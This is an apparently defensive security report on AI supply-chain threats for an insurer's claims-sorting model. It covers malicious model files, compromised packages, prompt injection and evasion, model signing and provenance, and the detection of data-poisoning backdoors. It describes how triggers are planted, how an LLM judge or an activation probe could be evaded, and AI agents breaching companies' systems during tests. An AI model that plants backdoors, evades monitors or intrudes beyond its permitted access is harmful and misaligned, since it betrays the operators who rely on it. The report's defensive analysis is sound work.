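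PyTorch's restricted loader would work better for most companies than the test suggests. In a wider survey of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, 15.4% contained a model that the loader would refuse. But even that rate is high enough to cause problems. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, switched off the restricted loader in their own code so that their models would load, which left their users without its protection.

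The DITTO scanner examines how a model uses a function as well as which function it names. It simulates loading the model, records the risky steps without carrying them out, and gives them to a language model to judge. In a test on 1,051 models, DITTO caught all 92 malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 harmless ones, or 0.7%. That rate would cut the 250 false alarms in the example above to about seven. DITTO took about four seconds per model, compared with a fraction of a second for the older scanners.

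These results are impressive, but nine of the malicious models came from research into gaps in existing scanners, which favours a tool designed to close those gaps. The results also depend heavily on the language model used as the judge. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker could also plant text in the file to make the judge classify it as harmless. DITTO caught this attack in preliminary tests, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work. The insurer would be better off accepting only safetensors files where it can, and using a restricted loader for the exceptions.

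Kellas and colleagues cite malicious model files found on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and a study that found the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. But some files that count as malicious are harmless demonstrations. Qin and colleagues describe the 24 malicious files that GPT-4.1-nano missed as obvious proofs of concept, such as a file that runs a command to print a message. They found nothing malicious in the 706 popular models they inspected by hand. They did not inspect the other 8,838 pickle models in popular repositories, which Hugging Face had marked "safe" or "caution", so these could include malicious models that its scanner missed.

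### The incident record

Attackers have also reached AI developers through ordinary software packages. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software, under the same name as a component of PyTorch's experimental "nightly" version. The installer chose the PyPI copy over the real component. According to PyTorch, the package sent out system details, files from the user's home folder and SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Users of the stable version were not affected. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

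Two years later an attacker targeted Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition library. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker first inserted code into the project's automated build, then published more malicious versions with an old access token that nobody had revoked. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the attacker used this access to install a cryptocurrency miner on users' machines.

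LiteLLM is software that connects programs to many vendors' language models, so the insurer might use it to reach the model that summarises its files. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that searched for passwords, cloud credentials and keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the suspected origin to Trivy, a security scanner in the project's own build pipeline. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI reports that the exposure lasted 2 hours 32 minutes, while LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because its report breaks the time down from upload to first report to removal.

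In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository that imitated an OpenAI release included a script that installed credential-stealing malware on Windows machines, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The page showed over 200,000 downloads, but HiddenLayer called the number "likely artificially inflated" in an earlier version of its post. In July, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers and collect credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder altered public models. The intruder was OpenAI's models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

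*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security startup Cathedral described how its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary information and internal messages. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said the agents had not reached its source code or model weights.

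| Incident | Code | Credentials | Model behaviour | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, in some | No | Kellas and colleagues |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | PyTorch |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Yes | Yes, a publishing token | No | PyPI |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | PyPI, LiteLLM |
| Imitation OpenAI release, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | HiddenLayer |
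| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Yes, third-party software | Not reported | No | TechRadar |

Some of the attackers in the table could probably have changed how a model behaved. LiteLLM sits between a program and its model, so malicious code there could have rewritten the model's answers, but the attackers looked for passwords instead. Credentials are useful at any company and easy to sell, while a wrong label on a claim is useful only to someone who has a claim.

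The last two incidents are weaker evidence of what criminals want, because OpenAI's models were taking part in an evaluation and Cathedral reported its findings through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The table also doesn't show how common each kind of attack is, because breaches of code and credentials are the ones investigators know how to document.

Existing controls would have prevented much of this damage. LiteLLM's official packaged version was unaffected because it specified exact versions of its components. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. It recommends a delay, such as three days, before installing a new release, which would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions. The same delay might not have been enough for PyTorch nightly, where the attack lasted about five days. It also must not hold up urgent security fixes. The insurer can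 specify exact versions and delay new releases without any knowledge of machine learning.

### Attacks on behaviour in use

Spammers have manipulated models for over twenty years, as the attacks on Sophos's and Gmail's filters show. They did not need to break into either company, because anyone can send an email and the filter's output determines whether it arrives.

The altered phishing pages described in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues are similar evidence. They made up only about 2% of the sample, which was limited to pages the detector was unsure about. Pages that fooled the detector completely would have been excluded, so the figure is a poor measure of how often attackers succeed.

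Malware detectors have the same weakness. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber showed that adding text from a video game to malicious files got most of them past Cylance's commercial detector, which relied on machine learning. Skylight tested a product that was in use, but did not show that criminals were using the attack.

The same is true of a well-known prompt injection from June 2025. Aim Security disclosed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

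Attackers have deceived a deployed language model. In 2025 a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says it has foiled the first-ever AI-orchestrated cyber attack* describes how the group told the model that it was working for a cybersecurity company and split the operation into innocent-looking tasks. The model then worked without human help about 80–90% of the time. The attackers used a vendor's model as a tool, and the targets' own models were not involved, so testing those models would not have helped. The targets needed ordinary defences against network scanning and stolen passwords.

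Attackers therefore choose targets according to how they make money. Someone who wants to break into a company will usually find code and credentials more useful, while a spammer or fraudster needs a particular answer from a model. The insurer faces both kinds of attacker. Extending existing controls is the right priority for its model server, but the claims sorter also needs tests with hostile emails, because a dishonest claimant can attack it without breaking into anything. There is less public evidence about insurance fraud than about spam, partly because companies have little reason to publish how fraudsters got past their checks.

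### Rare or unnoticed

None of these accounts describes a company losing money to a backdoored model. Either such attacks are rare or their victims don't notice them. The expected number of public reports in a year is

R = N × p × d

where N is the number of companies with a suitable model, p is the share that attackers hit, and d is the chance that a victim notices and reports the attack. Suppose 10,000 companies are exposed and attackers hit 1% of them, or 100. If half the victims notice and report it, there will be about 50 reports. If only 1% do, the expected number is one, and there is a 37% chance of none at all. An empty record is therefore weak evidence of safety unless d is reasonably high.

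The chance of detection is probably much lower for attacks on behaviour than for stolen credentials. A user reported the malicious LiteLLM release 79 minutes after it appeared, and 13 people reported it in total. But a mislabelled claim looks like an ordinary mistake. Companies miss even conventional break-ins. When Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, two said they had not noticed, according to Fortune (2026). The scanners described above would also miss a backdoor hidden in the weights, because they look for dangerous code.

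Backdoors are still probably rare, because the attacker has to get a company to adopt the model, guess what the company will use it for, and be in a position to profit from the wrong answer. A fraudster can avoid all this by trying different wordings on the sorter. Evasion is therefore probably far more common than backdoors, and both are probably more common than the public record shows.

Better incident reports would make attacks on models easier to identify. AVID's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain*, an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes an attack in which nobody tampered with a model, so a count of such entries would overstate the number of attacks on models. The OECD's AI incident monitor records details such as the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, as in its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*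 (2026). Those details don't show whether an attacker manipulated a model or stole a password. A useful report would state whether the attacker changed the code, the training data, the weights or only the input. It would also identify the exact model, preserve the hostile input, and record how long the attack lasted and who noticed it.

Good records helped the Ultralytics investigators work out where to look, because they showed that the first malicious releases had come through the project's own build process and the later ones had not. But companies also have to be willing to disclose attacks. An interview published by VCU News argues that Anthropic looked for and reported its break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed one first, and that concern for reputation took the place of regulation. An insurer whose claims-sorting model had led it to pay fraudulent claims would feel much less pressure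 to go public.

Even compulsory reporting would cover only the attacks that companies notice, so someone also has to look for the rest. If 50 insurers each investigated 200 random "routine" claims a month and pooled the results, they would cover 120,000 claims in a year. If they found no manipulation, they could be 95% confident that it affected fewer than about one in 40,000 such claims across the group, provided that their investigators could recognise it. An insurer can test that by having colleagues submit 20 manipulated claims without warning the investigators. If the investigators catch only one, the lack of reports from that insurer is very weak evidence that its claims weren't manipulated.

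## Whether a model's origin can be proved, and what that proves

The insurer may never notice that someone has manipulated its claims sorter, so it has good reason to be careful about which model it installs. It can use ordinary cryptography to prove that a file is exactly the one a particular publisher released. Proving how the publisher made the file is much harder, and neither proof rules out a backdoor.

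### How model signing works

The insurer's build pipeline accepted the backdoored download because the attacker had published a matching hash with the file. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a recorded hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, so it can't show that the file was ever the right one.

A digital signature ties the file to an identity. The publisher creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key but can't produce a new one. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard way to sign models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, an open-source signing system. With Sigstore, signing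 and checking go like this:

1. The publisher's tool computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in, for example with a work email account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and expires after about ten minutes. The tool signs the manifest and throws the private key away.
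4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, which shows that the publisher signed before the certificate expired.
5. Before loading the model, the insurer's tool recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, the identity and the log entry.

The signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. If M is the manifest, σ the signature and K the public key, the files pass when

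Verify(K, M, σ) = true, and H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every file i

where H is the hash function, fᵢ is a file as the insurer received it and hᵢ is its hash in the manifest. The insurer must also check that K belongs to the publisher it expected. An attacker can sign a tampered model under their own name, and both conditions in the formula will hold.

Publishers can also search the public log for signatures in their name that they did not make. But all of this depends on Sigstore working correctly. On 3 December 2026 the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw that had let an attacker with one stolen login token forge valid signatures indefinitely. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day they received the report. The model-signing tool is built on Sigstore's Python library, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, and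 that library was among those fixed. An insurer that uses the tool should therefore make sure it has the updated version.

### Who signs models

Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs models in its Granite family with Sigstore, though IBM's *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental and subject to change. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has tried a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

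Most of the models a company might download are on Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many open repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. If the insurer accepted only signed models, it would probably have to rule out most of those available. It would be more practical to require signatures from publishers known to sign and have someone review models from other publishers.

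Even a valid signature is easy to misread. One of NVIDIA's examples of a signed model is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature proves that NVIDIA published this copy, but the insurer still has to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right weights from Meta. The Kaggle prototype likewise establishes who uploaded a model, not who trained it. An attacker with an ordinary account would also get "signed" status, so the status helps only if the engineer reads the name beside it and knows which name to expect.

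NVIDIA instructs customers to download the public certificate from its catalogue service, which also supplies the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. The insurer can reduce this risk by saving a copy of the certificate and comparing any certificate it downloads later with that copy.

### Recording how a model was made

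A publisher can also sign a statement about how it built a file, called a provenance attestation. The best-known framework for these attestations is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). SLSA build provenance records the source repository, the exact version of the code and the automated process that built the file (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

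For the claims sorter, an attestation of this kind could record:

- the hash of the finished model;
- the training service that produced it;
- the version of the training script and its settings;
- the hash of the downloaded base model;
- the hash of the file of claims emails used for fine-tuning.

Ideally, the training service creates and signs the record without help from the engineer who started the job. If that engineer secretly added 500 poisoned emails to the training file, its hash would no longer match the approved file's hash, and the engineer would have to break into the service to hide the change. The record would not reveal the poisoning if the engineer had got the emails into the file before it was approved.

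In the attack on the Ultralytics software project, the first malicious releases carried valid attestations of origin because they came through the project's own build. The later ones had none, so a user who accepted only attested releases would have avoided them but still installed the first ones.

Attestations also differ in what they cover. Nesbitt found that PyPI's default attestation records which approved process uploaded a package but leaves out the SLSA build details. He also cites a study of 1,523 SLSA-related GitHub issues, in which researchers identified complicated implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles to adoption. A company that asks a supplier for an attestation should therefore specify what it must contain.

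Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that SLSA and in-toto, the format SLSA uses for signed statements, can't represent a model's ancestry because a model can have several parents, its training involves randomness, and the steps often take place at different companies. This probably overstates the problem with the format, since a SLSA statement can list several inputs. The bigger obstacle is that the work is split between companies. Even if the insurer documents its own fine-tuning perfectly, its record will end at the hash of the base model unless the earlier developers also published their records.

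A related proposal on GitHub by the user ralphbean treats the model signature, the SLSA record and the bill of materials as separate signed statements about the same model. Each company in the chain could then add its own statements without changing the previous company's.

### Why nobody can check the record by retraining

With ordinary software, a customer can sometimes check a build record by repeating the build. If the same source code and tools produce a file with the same hash, the customer no longer has to trust the developer's account of how the file was made. This is called a reproducible build.

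Training a model twice usually doesn't produce identical weights. Some of the randomness is deliberate, such as the starting values and the order of the examples, and developers can reproduce it by recording the random number generator's seed. Rounding differences are harder to control, because they depend on the order in which numbers are added. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has too few digits to keep the 1. So (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) equals 1. Graphics chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. Small differences in one step change the next, and after many steps the weights differ.

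Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that checking a model's hash cannot show whether the training described in its attestation produced it. Two honest runs of that training produce models with different hashes, so a mismatch is not evidence of fraud. The insurer can only decide whether to trust whoever signed the attestation.

Developers can force a fixed order of operations on identical hardware, though this is usually slower. But few customers could afford to repeat the pre-training of a large language model, and most developers don't release the training data. Linux distributions such as Debian compile packages from source themselves rather than rely on each programmer's own build, but no insurer could do the same with a model that took thousands of chips to train.

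Even exact reproduction would not show that a model is free of backdoors. Suppose the attacker trained the backdoored model on a file in which 500 emails contained the trigger phrase and had the label "routine". If the attacker published the file and training were perfectly reproducible, the insurer could retrain the model and get the same hash, with the same backdoor. This would prove that the training record was true, but the insurer would still have to notice the 500 emails to find the problem, which is at least possible when it has the data.

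A developer can also unknowingly publish a poisoned model with a valid signature if someone has planted material in the pre-training data. The signature does give the insurer a named organisation to judge. Unlike an anonymous account, a well-known developer has a reputation to lose and staff who answer reports of problems.

### The AI bill of materials

A signature identifies a model, but a company also needs to know which of its systems contain that model. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published minimum elements for an AI version, which they call an "SBOM for AI" and many people call an AI-BOM (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The document lists 50 elements in seven clusters and creates no legal requirements.

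This is how a shortened entry for the insurer's sorter might look:

| Cluster | Number of elements | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Written by the insurer's security team after the build on 3 November 2026; signed |
| System-level properties | 9 | Claims sorter, version 3; reads one mailbox and returns one of six labels |
| Models | 13 | Language model with eight billion weights; SHA-256 hash of the weight file; fine-tuned from a named base model; producers: the base model's developer, the account that republished it, the insurer |
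| Dataset properties | 10 | Claims emails from 2021 to 2025, labelled by clerks; includes medical data. Pre-training data: unknown |
| Infrastructure | 2 | PyTorch and other libraries; link to the server's hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Access to one mailbox only; program rejects labels that are not on the list; no certification |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Mislabelled 25 of 500 disguised emails; available 99.9% of the time |

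The "Models" entry is the most useful part of the AI-BOM against the backdoored download, because whoever fills it in has to record the account that republished the base model. A reviewer might then ask why the insurer got a popular model from an unfamiliar source. But an engineer who believed that the download came from the original developer would enter the developer's name, and the AI-BOM would contain the same mistake.

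On 29 July 2026 the US agency CISA and its partners updated the minimum elements for ordinary SBOMs. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), these apply to all software, including AI, and the G7 elements add to them. A company therefore needs both sets for an AI system. The ordinary list can be long. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects together relied on 11,508 software packages, including the packages that other packages need.

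The general guidance lets an SBOM leave out files that aren't code, which could include a model's weights, while the G7 list has a specific element for the hash of the model file. The general guidance also calls for exactly one producer for each component, but the G7 elements allow several, such as the companies that pre-trained and fine-tuned a model. This suits the warranty-claims system, whose model came from Meta through DeepSeek.

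CISA also wants an SBOM's author to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. This would be useful in the insurer's contract with the vendor of its file-summarising model. The insurer never receives the model's weights, so it would have to enter "unknown" for the hash. The vendor knows the hash, and if it entered "withheld", the insurer could at least ask why.

A signed bill of materials has much the same weakness as a signed model. The signature assures recipients that they have the document its author created, but CISA's guidance, which explains this, does not cover whether the contents are accurate and complete. For ordinary software, tools can analyse the finished program to find components missing from the list, but no comparable tool can examine a model's weights and list the datasets it was trained on.

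The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also says that an AI-BOM isn't enough by itself and has to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. Scanning works well for libraries but poorly for models, which rarely have CVE identifiers.

### Inferring ancestry from the weights

An AI-BOM depends on someone telling the truth, but a model's weights can contain evidence of their origin. Fine-tuning changes most weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model resembles its parent more than it resembles a model trained separately. In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that compares two language models and estimates whether they share an origin.

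According to Help Net Security, the tool works in two stages. The first compares the models' configurations without loading any weights, and classifies pairs with identical specifications as related. If the result is unclear, the second stage extracts five signals from the weights, including these four:

- **Embedding anchor similarity.** A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The tool compares how these lists relate to each other, a structure that is particular to one training run and survives fine-tuning.
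- **Embedding norm distribution.** The tool compares how large the embeddings are, which reflects how often each word appeared in the training text.
- **Norm layer fingerprint.** Small layers that keep the model's internal numbers in a steady range change little during fine-tuning.
- **Layer energy profile.** The tool compares how the size of the weights varies from one layer to the next.

The shortcut in the first stage is questionable because, as Help Net Security notes, a configuration file can't show whether a developer copied the weights or trained them independently. If two companies each trained a model from scratch using the published layout of the same Llama model, their specifications would be identical and the models would be classed as related in the first stage. That is tolerable for a quick search, but it is too weak a basis for the insurer to accuse a supplier of hiding a model's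 origin.

False matches become a serious problem in large searches. If the insurer compared one poisoned model with all two million on Hugging Face, a tool that wrongly matched 0.1% of unrelated pairs would report about 2,000 false matches. The same error rate would hardly matter if the insurer checked only its own 40 models.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with a known rate of false matches. The test relies on the many interchangeable units in a neural network. Shuffling the units in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 17 to have the same function in two models trained separately from random starting values, but in a fine-tuned copy it normally keeps the function it had in the parent.

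The test measures how similar the two models are, unit by unit. It then shuffles the units of one model T times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with similarity at least as high as the original) / (1 + T)

If the models are independent, the original order is one more random shuffle, so a low p is unlikely. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the original similarity, p is 0.001, a result that independent models would give only once in 1,000 tests. The researchers compared all 210 pairs from 21 open models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent.

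An attacker can defeat this version by shuffling the units before publishing, which is easy and doesn't change the model's behaviour. The researchers therefore built another test that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It withstood such disguises in their experiments but, unlike the first version, it has no exact error rate.

Neither tool would have revealed the backdoor in the insurer's sorter. The attacker did start from a popular open model, so a lineage test would confirm the stated parent. The features that survive legitimate fine-tuning would also tend to survive the training that added the backdoor. Lineage tests are more useful after someone has announced that a base model is poisoned, because they can identify copies whose publishers hid or forgot where the weights came from. They also require the weights of both models, so the insurer can't use them on its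 vendor's model.

### How flagged models spread

How much work such an announcement would cause depends on how widely models are reused. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the use of 16,977 Hugging Face models that appeared in Protect AI's public database of security problems. They searched for the models' names in GitHub code and in applications hosted on Hugging Face, and used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from them.

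| Route | Flagged models that took it | Where they ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | Repositories that produce 185 packages |
| Fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One text classifier appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 hosted applications, and other people had fine-tuned it into 24 models. The database flagged the classifier because its pickle file could run code when loaded. Only four of the 24 had switched to the safer safetensors format.

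The figures probably overstate the danger, because a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious and scanners raise many false alarms about pickle files. The most frequently mentioned model in the study was a test file from Hugging Face itself. But the study also undercounts derived models, because it relies on labels that uploaders fill in and misses models without them.

The insurer's problem is a backdoor in the weights, which is also different from most of what Nguyen and colleagues traced. Their study therefore shows the routes a poisoned model could take, but not how many models have inherited a backdoor.

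The researchers also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used the flagged models. None of the 195 distinct patterns they found included a check of where the model came from. In some, developers had explicitly allowed the download to run its own code. The lack of checks fits the low rate of signing, but it doesn't prove that nobody checks. The method finds common patterns, so it could miss a rare one, and some companies check models in a build pipeline before the code runs. Developers who check carefully are also less likely to use a flagged model.

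### What provenance is worth after an incident

The main reply to these doubts is that provenance was never meant to certify good behaviour. Nesbitt accepts that a signature normally has almost no visible benefit, but argues that it becomes useful when someone breaks into a build server or swaps a file. For models, the most convincing uses of provenance are recalling affected models, assigning blame and responding to incidents.

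Recall means finding and withdrawing every affected copy. If a researcher announced that a popular base model contained a backdoor, a search for that model's hash would miss the insurer's sorter, because fine-tuning changed the hash. With an AI-BOM that lists the base model, the insurer could find the sorter in minutes. Without one, it would have to ask every team or run lineage tests on every model it owns.

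Assigning blame means working out who introduced the problem, as attestations helped investigators do after the Ultralytics attack. For a model, a chain of records could show whether the backdoor was already in the base model or entered during the insurer's fine-tuning. The insurer needs to know this before responding, because a new download would fix only a backdoor that came with the base model.

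ANSSI, the French agency that helped write the G7 guidance, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that an AI-BOM speeds up the response to vulnerabilities and breaches. CISA says much the same about ordinary SBOMs. Neither gives a figure for the time saved. A faster response also helps only once someone has discovered the problem, so even perfect records won't prompt a recall for a backdoor that nobody finds.

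Investigators could measure how well provenance prevents attacks by asking, for each past incident, whether a signature or attestation check would have blocked the malicious file. The fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face would have failed a check for OpenAI's identity, if OpenAI signed the real model and users knew to look. The first malicious Ultralytics releases would have passed. A count across 50 or 100 incidents would show how often attackers take over a genuine publisher's process rather than imitate a publisher.

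The value of provenance records in a recall is easier to test, because a company can stage the incident itself. A security team could pick a harmless base model, have colleagues build 20 systems from copies of it, some renamed and some fine-tuned, and then announce that the base model is poisoned. One group of responders would have AI-BOMs and signed records, and another would have only the usual inventory. The company would compare how many of the 20 systems each group found, how long the search took and how many unaffected systems it shut down. If the group with the records found 19 in an hour and the other found 12 in a week, the cost of keeping the records would be easy to defend. If both groups missed the renamed copies, the company would do better to spend the money on lineage testing.

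## Whether inspection can find a hidden backdoor

To find a backdoor before installing the claims sorter, rather than recall the model later, the insurer would have to inspect the weights it has downloaded. At present inspection finds some backdoors, mostly simple ones, but a clean result doesn't rule one out. If inspection were reliable, a validation team could clear a model for use, and the insurer would have less need to limit what the model can reach.

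### How poisoned data becomes a backdoor

Suppose an attacker slips 500 emails into a training file of 100,000. Each describes a suspicious claim, contains the phrase "as agreed with your regional office" and has the label "routine". At first the model gets these emails wrong, because everything else in them points to a fraud check. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. No honest email contains the phrase, so linking it to "routine" corrects the 500 mistakes without causing new ones. The result is a model with two behaviours:

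P(y | x) = P_attack(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and P_normal(y | x) otherwise

An attacker who has a model's weights can insert a backdoor without retraining the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that edits the weights directly. It needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and the resulting backdoors often worked almost every time.

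### The 250-document experiment

An attacker can also poison pre-training data by publishing text on the web. Earlier studies assumed that this required control of a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to write 260 million tokens of poison, and more for larger models.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce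 gibberish after the trigger.

The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

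Gibberish is harmless and would be useless to a fraudster. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pre-training, without fine-tuning the model. In a second experiment they made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages could plant a subtle instruction about insurance claims that survives all of a commercial model's later training. The largest commercial models are also probably far bigger than any in the study.

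The fine-tuning tests are closer to the insurer's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data made little difference. The insurer therefore probably can't protect its monthly retraining by diluting hostile emails with more honest ones.

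### Ways to inspect a model

Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected result. For the sorter, an inspector would search for a short text t that makes the model label almost every email "routine":

minimise over t: (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ + t), "routine")

Here xᵢ + t is the i-th of n test emails with t added, f is the sorter, and L measures how far its answer is from "routine". It should take a long or strange t to make a clean model answer "routine", but a backdoored model's trigger is enough. The inspector would repeat the search for each of the six labels. Searching is harder for text than for images, because a program can improve t in tiny steps for an image but can't change one word into another that way. It is harder still for a chatbot, because there is no short list of possible answers to test.

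Weight analysis looks for backdoors without running the model. Researchers compute statistics from the weights of many clean and backdoored models, then train a detector to tell the two groups apart. This is fast, but the detector must be trained on models that resemble the suspect one.

Other methods read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A simple classifier called a probe learns which activations accompany bad behaviour. Researchers often evaluate such detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes with AUCs above 0.99 at detecting when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave.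 In *LLM Forensics* (2026), activations separated prompts with known triggers from other prompts almost perfectly.

Despite these high scores, a probe can detect the backdoor only when the trigger is in the input, because the trigger can't affect the activations until then. This is true even of the probes that were trained without knowledge of the trigger. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring the sorter in use than to checking it before purchase. An attacker who knew about the probe could also train the backdoor to avoid it.

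### What TrojAI found

The largest public test of these ideas was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It started in 2020, and its final report appeared in January 2026. Several teams built detectors, and NIST scored them on models the teams had never seen. NIST also held back another set of models to check whether a detector had merely adapted to the main test.

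Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis did best on small models with good reference sets. But results depended heavily on details a buyer wouldn't know. In a round on models that detect malicious Android apps, the best existing method the organisers tried had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one poisoning strategy. Many detectors were sensitive to settings such as how long the developer had trained the model. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

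Clean models also caused false alarms. If most cows in a model's training images are in fields, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can wrongly flag this shortcut as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" trojans and point out that an attacker can exploit them too.

The results for language models were much worse. The report describes traditional detection as obsolete and computationally infeasible for them, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. TrojAI also left out models with more than about seven billion weights, so even the insurer's eight-billion-weight sorter is outside the tested range. The teams could not guarantee that they had removed a backdoor they found, so an insurer that finds one should replace the model rather than try to repair it.

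### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner from Microsoft, published a few days after the TrojAI report, is more encouraging. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue the text, under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
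2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string before some ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model process the trigger separately from the question, give less varied answers and depart from its normal ones.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It didn't always have to recover the exact trigger, because part of one was often enough to set off the backdoor.

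These are good results, but the 41 models all had the same trigger and hostile sentence, so they are weak evidence about other backdoors. With only 13 clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The last step also requires some idea of the harm to look for, since insecure code needed a separate test.

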